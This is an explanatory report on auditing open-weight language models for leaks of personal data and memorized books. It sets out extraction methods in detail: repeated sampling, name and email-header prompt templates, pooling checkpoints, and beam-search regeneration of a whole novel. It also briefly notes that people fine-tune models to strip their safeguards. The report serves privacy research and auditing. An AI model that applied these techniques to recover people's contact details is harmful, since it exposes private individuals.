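# Privacy leakage from open-weight language models under adversarial prompting, and how it is audited

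## How a downloadable model can reveal personal data

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, the training corpus, much of which comes from the public web. The model stores some of the names, email addresses and phone numbers that appear on web pages, and it outputs them when given the right prompt. Researchers call storing these details memorization and recovering them extraction. They usually call the details personally identifiable information (PII), while data protection law uses a broader term, personal data.

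An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its weights, the numbers set during training. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that handled the most text on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. Anyone can test such a model for leaks without asking its developer, but proving that an output is a leak requires more than the weights.

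### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of a whole passage:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model assigns to passages in the corpus. The objective does not distinguish a rule of grammar from a home address. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the optimal solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the corpus. Some memorization is harmless, as when GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completed a street address in San Francisco with a correct zip code for the city in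 the paper's example.

To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes only from the 40 or so most probable tokens. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

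The decoding method affects what an attacker recovers. Suppose a prompt breaks off four digits before the end of someone's phone number, and each digit is one token. A model that has learned nothing about the number gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so all four come out right once in 10,000 tries. If training has raised that probability to 0.3 per digit, greedy decoding may still miss the number, because a wrong digit may have a probability of 0.4. But the four correct digits together have a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, so a thousand random samples will contain the true number about eight times, along with some 990 wrong ones. An attacker who already has a candidate number and can read the token probabilities can calculate the probability the model assigns to it without sampling.

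Developers build models in stages, and each stage can put personal data into the weights. Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe the usual three stages in *LLM-PBE*, a toolkit for privacy testing. Pretraining on a large, varied corpus produces a base model, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on narrower datasets, such as questions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts it towards responses that people rate highly. These last two stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into a chat model that follows instructions and declines some requests. Other people often train the model further. A hospital or a law firm, for example, can fine-tune the released weights on its own letters or case files, and the resulting model contains traces of text from two different owners.

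### Three things called leakage

The word "leakage" covers several problems that have little in common technically.

A downloadable model can reveal personal data by reproducing text from its training data. In the best-known early case, GPT-2 produced one person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate. These details came from the model's weights, since the prompt contained none of them.

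A model can also reveal text in its input, even if it hasn't memorized that text. Many products add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, or fetch documents from a connected database and add them before the model answers. If a company's assistant has access to the personnel folder and nobody has set the permissions properly, an employee who asks about pay bands may get a colleague's salary letter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that protection against memorization does not prevent leaks from over-permissive retrieval. An evaluation therefore has to specify where the data were.

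The remaining problem is that a model can infer personal details from what someone writes. Someone who posts about marking essays before the school run is probably a teacher with a child, and a capable model will draw that conclusion even if the post is new and no training document mentions its writer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) draws the field's basic division between memorization, where a model stores and reproduces particular training examples, and inference, where it derives attributes such as age, location or occupation from the text it is given.

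*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) draws on 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the preceding decade to argue that memorization gets too much attention and that the most pressing harms come from data collection, leaks from the context and surveillance by inference. That may well be right for AI products as a whole, but memorization matters relatively more for a downloadable model. Memorized text is in the file and is copied with it, whereas the databases and logs belong to whoever runs a particular deployment.

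### Open weights and open data

A model's weights can be available to download even when its training data is not. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes releases of weights alone, such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, from those that also include the training data and code, such as Marin, EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much of their training data, but not all of it. Below, "fully open" refers to models with a public training corpus.

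In August 2026, Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

An auditor can check whether an email address in a model's output was in the training data if that data is public. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection that the auditor can search for the address. The Pile also includes roughly 500,000 emails from the failed energy company Enron, and *Understanding PII Leakage in Large Language Models*, by Cheng, Li and colleagues, lists these emails among the standard datasets for this research. If the model is a recent Qwen, the auditor can only search the web. A hit shows that the address exists, but not that Alibaba's crawler collected the page. A failed search does not show that the address was missing from the training data, because pages disappear.

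Full openness is also easy to lose. Once somebody fine-tunes Pythia on private records, the corpus behind the new model is partly secret again.

### What a download allows

A company that offers its model only through its own service can limit the number of queries, filter prompts and answers, hide token probabilities, close accounts and change the model at any time. None of these controls apply to a person who has the weights on their own machine. They can query the model as often as their hardware permits, read the probability of every token and choose any decoding method.

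A person running the weights also controls the chat format. A chat model expects its input in a fixed layout, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A hosted service normally inserts these markers, but a person running the weights writes the whole sequence. They can leave the markers out and have the model continue a raw document, or write the first words of the model's answer and have it continue from there.

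Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily disable any filter outside the model, and that no central party can monitor use. They add that users can also change the model itself, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If someone's phone number is in the weights, a corrected version protects them only from people who switch to it.

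To estimate what personal data a determined person could extract from a downloadable model, an auditor has to use the same methods that person could use. Putting polite questions to a chat model through its normal interface shows only what an ordinary user might come across by accident.

Audit reports usually summarize such freedoms as black-box, grey-box or white-box access, but authorities define these labels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, the internal activations and the ability to fine-tune. The paper puts training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. In the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy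 of attacks on machine learning (2025), which defines these terms for predictive systems, a white-box attacker has full knowledge, including of the training data. An attacker who knows the parameters but not the data has only gray-box knowledge.

| What the auditor has | Casper and colleagues, 2024 | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Black-box | Black-box |
| Outputs and token probabilities | Grey-box | Black-box |
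| Weights, but no training corpus | White-box | Gray-box |
| Weights and training corpus | White-box plus outside-the-box | White-box |

Most audits of open-weight models belong in the third row. Readers of an audit labeled "white-box" should therefore check whether the auditor had the training corpus.

### The GPT-2 study

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that language models memorize training text. At the time, many researchers assumed that large models hardly memorized, because they did almost as well on new text as on their training text. The study showed that a model can do about equally well on both on average and still have memorized individual passages.

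The team generated 600,000 samples from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A third started from an empty prompt. Another third used a very high temperature for the first twenty tokens, to produce unusual openings, and a lower one after that. The last third began with five to ten tokens of text from the web. The team then had to guess which samples were memorized. Picking those to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability worked badly, because repetitive filler also scores high. It worked better to compare GPT-2 with a smaller model or an ordinary file compressor. A sample was a good candidate if GPT-2 gave it a high probability but the smaller model gave it a low one, or the compressor could not shrink it much.

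Eighteen combinations of generation and ranking methods produced 1,800 candidate sequences. The researchers searched for each one on Google by hand and sent the list to GPT-2's creators at OpenAI, who checked it against the unpublished training corpus. These checks confirmed that 604 of the candidates, a third of the list, were memorized. In the best combination, two thirds were.

Most of the 604 items were not private in any ordinary sense. News text, log files and licences made up a large share. Forty-six contained names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. Some items were very rare in the corpus. The usernames of six people in one chat conversation came from a single document. A random 87-character string also came from a single document, where it occurred ten times. The model also reproduced text that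 had since disappeared from its original web pages.

The figure of 604 is a lower bound, because the team inspected only 1,800 of 600,000 samples and used simple prompts. GPT-2 is also an old, small model, and later researchers have extracted training text on a far larger scale. The procedure of generating samples, ranking them and verifying matches is still in use. The team treated GPT-2 as a black box, using its outputs and token probabilities but not inspecting its weights. To verify matches, however, it relied on OpenAI to search the training data, which nobody else could access.

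### The auditor's three questions

*Did the model output the value?* A model will repeat almost any string in its prompt, so the value has to appear in the continuation and not in the prompt. The number of attempts also matters, as the phone number example showed. At this stage, a value is only a string with the right format, and it may be real or invented. Makhlouf and colleagues count these "extracted" values separately and do not treat them as leaks.

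*Was it in the training corpus?* In the same study, a value counts as verified only if it occurs both in the original Enron emails and in the Enron part of the Pile. This check rules out many extracted values. According to Cheng and colleagues, only a relatively small fraction of the PII that researchers extract from models is genuine. A phone number that the model invented may still belong to someone, which is a nuisance for that person but not evidence of memorization.

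Even when a value is verified as correct, the model may have guessed it from cues in the prompt rather than memorized it. Given Jane Doe's name and employer, for example, a model can propose jane.doe at the company's domain without ever having seen her address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures such cues by the longest run of characters that the prompt and the target share, as a fraction of the target's length. The study tested three multilingual models with a public corpus in 32 languages. Recovery of email addresses and phone numbers fell almost to zero on prompts with little overlap. Many of the "recovered" phone numbers followed prompts that already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number from the same office.

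Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work mostly mistook guesses based on cues in the prompt for memorization. Their evidence is strong for email addresses that follow a person's name, but the three models they used are neither large nor recent. The evidence also does not carry over to everything a model reproduces. GPT-2, for example, produced a random string of 87 characters, which it could not have guessed from cues.

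## Extraction measured against a known training corpus

Fully open models such as Pythia allow the most reliable measurements of how much training text an attacker can recover, because an auditor can search the training corpus for every output. But the measured rate for a single model can vary severalfold depending on the prompt, how long a match must be to count, and the number of attempts.

### Prompting with and without the corpus

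To test for discoverable extraction, an auditor splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and counts the passage as extracted if the model continues with the exact suffix. For example, if the corpus contains a letter that ends with its sender's address, the auditor can give the model the exact lines before the address and see whether the address follows. Researchers usually make both parts 50 tokens long, a little under 40 words each, and decode greedily, so each passage gets one attempt and a yes-or-no result.

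*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines extractable memorization as training text that an attacker without access to the training data can prompt the model to produce.

Extractable memorization estimates what someone without access to the training data could extract from the model. Discoverable extraction comes closer to estimating what the weights hold, including text that the model produces only when prompted with the words that precede it. Some people already have those words. A former colleague may have the first page of a letter, and a web page may still show the text around a phone number that its owner has removed.

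Before 2023, tests that prompted models with true prefixes from their training data had found that many models memorize roughly 1% of that data, whereas the GPT-2 study had verified only about 0.00001% of that model's corpus. The gap might have arisen because prompting with real training text worked far better, or because attackers had been recovering a great deal of training text but had no way to check it.

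### A billion tokens from each model

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper also describes an attack on ChatGPT, repeated the extraction procedure used on GPT-2 on nine models with public training corpora: three GPT-Neo, four Pythia and two RedPajama-INCITE models. The models have between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters.

The team downloaded 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and used random five-token blocks from it as prompts. Five tokens are only a few words, so each prompt contained very little information about what might follow. Each model continued these prompts until it had produced a billion tokens.

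The team then had to search the training corpus for every stretch of that output. Reading through hundreds of gigabytes for each query would take far too long, so they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of its suffix, the text from that position to the end. To look up a string, a program compares it with the text at the middle of the list, keeps the half where the string belongs, and repeats. Even with a trillion positions, this takes only about 40 steps.

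A match counted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens of output occurred word for word in the corpus. To choose that length, the researchers measured the accidental overlap between the largest training set and news articles written after it was assembled. Leaving out direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens and doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded output with little variety, such as runs of blank space or lists of numbers.

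Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens the models produced fell inside such a match. This percentage is hard to interpret because a model that reproduced one software licence thousands of times would score high while revealing almost nothing. The number of different 50-token sequences is more informative. It ranged from about 365,000 for the smallest GPT-Neo to 2.9 million for the larger RedPajama model, compared with about 600 verified items from GPT-2. These sequences overlap, since a 60-token passage contains eleven of them, so the number of separate passages is smaller. The counts also don't show how many of the passages concern a person. But they do show that the older attacks had worked much better than anyone could verify.

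The models were still producing new training text after generating a billion tokens. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more unique training text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but it began repeating itself sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it. A ranking of models by leakage can therefore depend on how many tokens the auditor generates.

Nasr and colleagues estimated how many unique memorized sequences each model would eventually reveal. They used the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the frequencies of the strings seen so far to predict the chance that the next one will be new. They chose it over the formula ecologists use to count fish in a lake, which estimates the population as NK/L when N fish are marked and L of the K fish caught later carry a mark. That formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, whereas a model produces some memorized strings constantly and others hardly ever. Simulating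 many further draws with Good–Turing gave totals of between 2.1 million and 11.3 million sequences. These estimates are low. For GPT-Neo 6B, the method predicted about 3.6 million, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

They also compared the two measures directly on passages from the Pile that an earlier study had tested on GPT-Neo 6B with true prefixes.

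| | Extracted with the true prefix | Not extracted with the true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Also found with random prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found with random prompts | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Random prompting recovered a little over a third of the passages that the true prefix recovered, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. It also recovered 618 passages that the true prefix missed, so discoverable extraction is not a strict upper limit on what an attacker can get, although people often treat it as one. Greedy decoding probably explains many of those misses, since it gives each passage only one chance. The true prefix worked on 30% of the test passages, against roughly 1% in ordinary samples of training data, so the proportions in the table describe this test set, not the whole Pile.

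### A merged dataset for undisclosed corpora

For models without a public training corpus, Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by merging four large public datasets: the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. The merged text took up nine terabytes and its suffix array 45 terabytes. They split the array into 32 parts because no single machine could hold it in memory. Building the arrays and running every search in the paper took three weeks on one large cloud computer.

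If a model produces a passage of 50 varied tokens that also occurs in this collection, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The passage was probably on the web when the developer collected its data, and probably in the training corpus too. The method misses any training text that the four datasets lack, so it gives a lower bound. The table shows some results, each from a billion generated tokens.

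| Model | Training corpus | Output tokens in a match | Unique 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Public | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Public | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama 7B | Public | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| OPT 1.3B | Undisclosed | 0.031% | 38,941 |
| Falcon 7B | Undisclosed | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| Mistral 7B | Undisclosed | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| LLaMA 65B | Undisclosed | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |

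Comparisons within the lower half of the table need care because a higher rate may mean that a model memorized more or that the merged dataset more closely resembles its training corpus. Mistral's rate is more than seven times Falcon's, and the difference is probably real, since the merged dataset includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data and should have made Falcon's leaks easier to find. Nasr and colleagues also observed that models trained unusually long for their size, such as LLaMA, leaked more than briefly trained ones such as OPT. Developers train small models for longer because this makes them cheaper to run at a given quality, but it also appears to increase leakage.

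A more troublesome limitation for personal data is that the merged dataset catches text shared by several web collections but misses documents that only one developer obtained, such as a purchased archive or a set of customer emails. Even if the model recites such a document exactly, an auditor will see no match.

### From a yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding can fail to extract text that a model has memorized almost perfectly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix but ranked the correct next token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and drifted away from the passage. The usual test, which relies on greedy decoding, therefore records the passage as safe. Had the model been given the correct token at that point,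 it would have ranked every remaining token first. Random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with p_z, the probability that the model generates the exact suffix after the prefix. An auditor can calculate p_z without sampling by running the model once on the complete passage, adjusting the probability of each true suffix token for the decoding method, and multiplying the results. This takes no more computation than the greedy test.

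If the model gives each of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 90%, it produces the whole suffix only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Even a 1% suffix probability therefore means that the model gave nearly every token a very high probability, which seldom happens with text outside its training data.

The number of attempts follows from the same figure. The chance of missing the suffix n times in a row is (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so to get at least one hit with probability p an attacker needs

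n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

If a model has a 0.1% chance of generating a particular suffix on each attempt, 693 attempts give a 50% chance of generating it at least once, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance. Generating that many 50-token continuations takes a modest amount of work on a home computer.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails in the Pile. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of them in a single attempt with greedy decoding, and at most 9.04% with repeated sampling. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%, so greedy decoding missed more passages in the larger model.

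With hundreds of thousands of attempts, a model might also produce the right text by luck. To check for this, the team ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that Pythia had not seen. With 500,000 attempts per email and a required 90% chance of success, Pythia 2.8B generated 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones. The difference is large, but spam and office correspondence are different kinds of writing, and some of the matches at the largest numbers of attempts may be chance.

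The greedy test can also overstate the risk. It gives a rate of 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B on the Enron sample, but almost nothing in that sample is extractable if a service allows ten queries and extraction must be nearly certain to succeed. The test can even rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaks more for any given number of attempts and required chance of success.

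Hayes and colleagues do not set a standard number of attempts, because it depends on what is at stake. A developer might accept a model that readily produces common phrases but not one that readily produces personal details. One success in several thousand attempts can be enough for a criminal testing credit card numbers, since a payment system will show which number is real. They suggest basing the tolerance on the number of queries an attacker can make and enforcing it with rate limits, though nobody can enforce those limits on a downloaded model.

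### Fourteen models and two hundred books

Copyright litigation has produced the most detailed study of what open-weight models memorize. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest, including famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

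The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby* alone. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the last 50 tokens of at least one extracted passage.

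To check that the 0.1% threshold excluded lucky guesses, the researchers ran the procedure on books the models could not have memorized. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, and in one such book the model passed the threshold in only four places. All four contained famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned elsewhere. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books from 2025, after the training cutoff. In the book they describe most fully, no passage came within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

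Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had coverage below 2% for most titles. But its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was about 96%, and it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, it had at least a 50% chance of producing the exact next 50 tokens. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was under 0.4% in every model.

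Training choices affect extraction, since models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, about 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model.

The team also had Llama 3.1 70B generate *Harry Potter* in a single run. They gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a decoding method that follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The software fed the model its own recent output as the next prompt and inserted the next chapter heading at the end of each chapter. This produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Anyone with the weights can do the same. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines whether books can be extracted from commercial services.

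Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of a random sample of Books3 passages, but this average is misleading because the 0.6% includes complete novels. Defendants in copyright cases have used low averages like this to describe memorization as a rare bug.

Personal data raises the same problem. Suppose a corpus contains one passage about each of 100,000 people and an audit reports an extraction rate of 0.6%. The model could expose 600 people completely and the rest not at all. Most people would then be safe, but the rate wouldn't identify the 600 who aren't. Testing a random sample wouldn't settle the question for a particular person either, because 10,000 passages drawn from a corpus of billions will almost certainly not include theirs. That person needs the extraction probability for their own record, which anyone with the weights and the text of the record can calculate.

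Even that calculation depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, though longer prefixes made little difference for some other books. A low probability at a single prefix length is therefore weak evidence that a record is safe. But the rates for famous novels do not carry over to private individuals, whose details appear on the web far less often than quotations from *Harry Potter*.

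### Close copies

An exact-match test does not count a passage as extracted if even one comma differs from the training text. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model's most probable continuation differed from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. That version had a probability of 14.8%, and the exact text had 14.3%. A reader would count both as memorized, so measuring the risk means adding up the probabilities of all such near-identical versions.

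A passage has too many close variants to list them all. Researchers measure closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ by at most two replacements. Researchers can sample the model's output instead of listing variants, but a reliable estimate for a passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing takes about 100,000 samples.

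Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a method that needs much less computation, about as much as generating 20 ordinary samples. At each step, their program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations by its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last step it keeps all 800, selects those within five edits of the true text, and adds up their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of near-verbatim extraction, since the program may have dropped other close versions at earlier steps.

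Such a narrow search works because memorized text rarely departs from the model's most likely token. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the probability of the whole continuation below 0.1%. A continuation above that threshold can therefore contain at most nine.

For the *Gatsby* sentence, the method gave a total probability of 71.6%, five times that of the exact text. The researchers also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model. The table gives the share they extracted under each combination of rules.

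| | Greedy decoding, one attempt | Probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The most permissive matching rule finds more than four times as much as the standard one. Looser matching alone does not explain the increase, because all the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training cutoff.

The gain was larger for a famous book in a large model. Llama 2 70B yielded 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that the exact test had missed. For four fifths of these, sampling from the top 40 tokens could never have produced the exact text. The extracted text often differed from the original by as little as a space beside a dash. The smallest Llama 2 yielded only 76 such passages, so exact matching misses more in larger models.

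Approximate matching catches leaks that an exact test would miss, such as a postal address with different line breaks. But five edits can also change the last digits of a phone number, and a passage that is 90% correct but has the wrong number would pass. An auditor who accepts close copies of the surrounding text should still require the identifier itself to match exactly.

### Several prompts and several models

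All these tests fix one prompt and one model, but a real attacker can vary both. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) counts a passage as extracted if any of several prompts makes any of several related models reproduce it. The paper calls this composite discoverable memorization.

They used Pythia because EleutherAI published it in many sizes, along with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They drew 100,000 passages from the first 100,000 training steps and tested only later checkpoints, so that every version tested had already been trained on all the passages.

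Later checkpoints, larger models and longer prompts all yielded more training text on average, but some passages could be extracted only with a short prompt, or only from a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint. Pooling the checkpoints raised the extraction rate to more than one and a half times that of the best single checkpoint. Varying two things at once, such as prompt length and model size, raised it to two or three times the rate of the standard setup. An attacker who has 500 tokens of context needs nothing more to try the last 50 alone or to put random characters in front.

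In a smaller test on personal data, More and colleagues picked 2,000 identifiers from the Pile, cut each text off just before the identifier, and counted a success if the correct value appeared anywhere in the model's next 100 tokens.

| Setup | Identifiers recovered |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 22.16% |
| Any of several model sizes | 30.97% |
| Any of several training checkpoints | 33.07% |

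The increase matters for open-weight releases because an attacker can combine the newest version with older ones and with smaller models from the same family.

The rates themselves are less convincing. The researchers did not run the same prompts on identifiers that Pythia had never seen, so an unknown share of the successes may be guesses from the surrounding text. Each extra model also adds another chance for a lucky guess to count as a success. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, but an attacker would have to work out which of the candidates from all the models were genuine, a difficulty that More and colleagues acknowledge.

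### What a match proves at different lengths

The guessing problem affects every extraction test to some degree. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a match with the training corpus is evidence of memorization only if the same procedure rarely succeeds on comparable text from outside it. To illustrate, they asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones. Testing only the training passages would have made this copying look like a very high rate of extraction.

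The definition that Nasr and colleagues gave in 2023 technically allows this test, since it permits any prompt an attacker can write. The GPT-2 study addressed the same loophole by using only short prompts. Cooper and colleagues prefer to allow any prompt and run it on both kinds of text.

The main experiment compares 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. Both sets had the same format, and the model received a 50-token prefix from each passage. With greedy decoding, it reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, calibrated on the newer passages, was 1.84%. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% figure comes from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

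Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim* that fifty tokens is also the shortest output researchers tend to accept as evidence. The Wikipedia experiment supports that convention and shows why shorter outputs are unreliable evidence. Any good model can easily produce a short ending such as "was an American actor and film director", whether or not it has seen the article.

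Auditors can also use comparable text to set the threshold, instead of fixing it at a value such as 0.1%. The auditor calculates the probability of each outside passage, ranks the passages, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen small fraction exceed it. A training passage counts as memorized if it exceeds the same threshold. With N outside passages, the lowest false-positive rate the auditor can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.02% for 5,000. The guarantee holds only if the outside passages are comparable and absent from the corpus. Cooper and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. After subtracting it, they found memorization in 2.64% of the 50-token endings and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, although the shorter endings had produced far more matches.

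The whole-book comparison paired each title with a newer one by the same author. *The Hunger Games*, for example, was paired with its 2025 prequel, after the prequel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe were removed. The highest probability for any passage in the newer books was around 10⁻²¹, so the 0.1% threshold in the earlier book study was an extremely cautious test of memorization.

A probability just above 10⁻²¹ can show that a model has memorized a passage, but generating that passage at a thousand attempts per second would take several times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. The passage's probability must exceed a threshold set by comparable text, and an attacker must be able to generate the passage with near-certainty within a realistic number of attempts. By the first condition alone, Llama 3.1 70B has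 memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% is extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Because the 2023 and 2026 definitions share a name, readers need to know which one an auditor used to interpret a reported rate of "extractable memorization".

Counting only matches of at least 50 tokens works well for books, which contain thousands of passages that long, so an auditor misses little by ignoring shorter matches. But this rule can overlook a leaked phone number, which is only a few tokens long. If a model outputs a person's name and correct number and then diverges from the original text, the match may end after 15 tokens and not be counted.

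Calculating probabilities over 50 tokens does not solve this. Suppose a model produces someone's ten-token phone number half the time, then gives each of the next 40 tokens of small talk a probability of 80%. The probability of the whole suffix is 0.5 × 0.8⁴⁰, or less than 0.01%, which is well below the 0.1% threshold, even though an attacker would get the number in about half of attempts.

Shortening the rule to ten tokens would detect the phone number, but it would also count text the model had guessed. The number of such guesses is hard to estimate because the Wikipedia figures come from encyclopedia prose. Random digits are harder to guess than prose, but Luo and colleagues found that a prompt containing the same office's fax number may reveal most of them. To measure leakage of phone numbers, an auditor needs comparison numbers that have the same format, appear in similar text and were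 never in the corpus.

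## Probes for email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers

Researchers require a 50-token match as evidence that a model has memorized text, and a phone number is too short to meet that requirement. Studies of personal identifiers therefore look for the identifier itself. A program scans the model's output for strings formatted like email addresses, phone numbers or account handles, and the researchers check each one against the training data or a known target. The number of real identifiers they find depends heavily on the prompt.

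### Four kinds of prompt

| Prompt | Example | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| True training prefix | The text that comes before the address in the training data | Part of the training document |
| Format only | An email header with the From, To and Subject lines left empty | What documents in the corpus look like |
| Targeted request | "For more support, please send an email to" | The type of identifier |
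| Name template | "The email address of Jane Doe is" | A person's name |

An attacker who wants any real contact details, for instance to send spam, can use a blank header or a targeted request. An attacker who wants a particular person's details needs a name template or, if they can get it, a piece of the original text.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished between memorizing an email address and associating it with its owner, a distinction that most later studies use. By their definition, a model has memorized an address if it produces it when prompted with some passage from the training data. It associates the address with its owner if it produces it in response to a prompt that an outsider could write, usually one containing the owner's name. They tested three GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and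 addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out Enron's own addresses because anyone can guess them from the pattern first.last@enron.com.

The largest model recovered 285 addresses, or 8.8%, when given the 200 tokens before each one. It recovered one when given only a sentence like the one in the last row of the table. It recovered 40 with a template that imitated the header of a quoted email, with the words "Original Message" and a From line before the name. When Huang and colleagues cut that template down to the name and the opening bracket of the address field, the model recovered none. They concluded that it was mostly continuing familiar sequences of text and had hardly learned which address belonged to whom.

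They also ran the quoted-header template on an equal number of addresses outside the training corpus. The model got 0.19% of those right, compared with 1.24% of the addresses in the corpus, so guessing explains only a small part of the result. Guessing explains much more when the attacker knows the domain. With five example pairs from the same domain in the prompt, the model found 37% of addresses, but a simple program applying common naming patterns found 47%.

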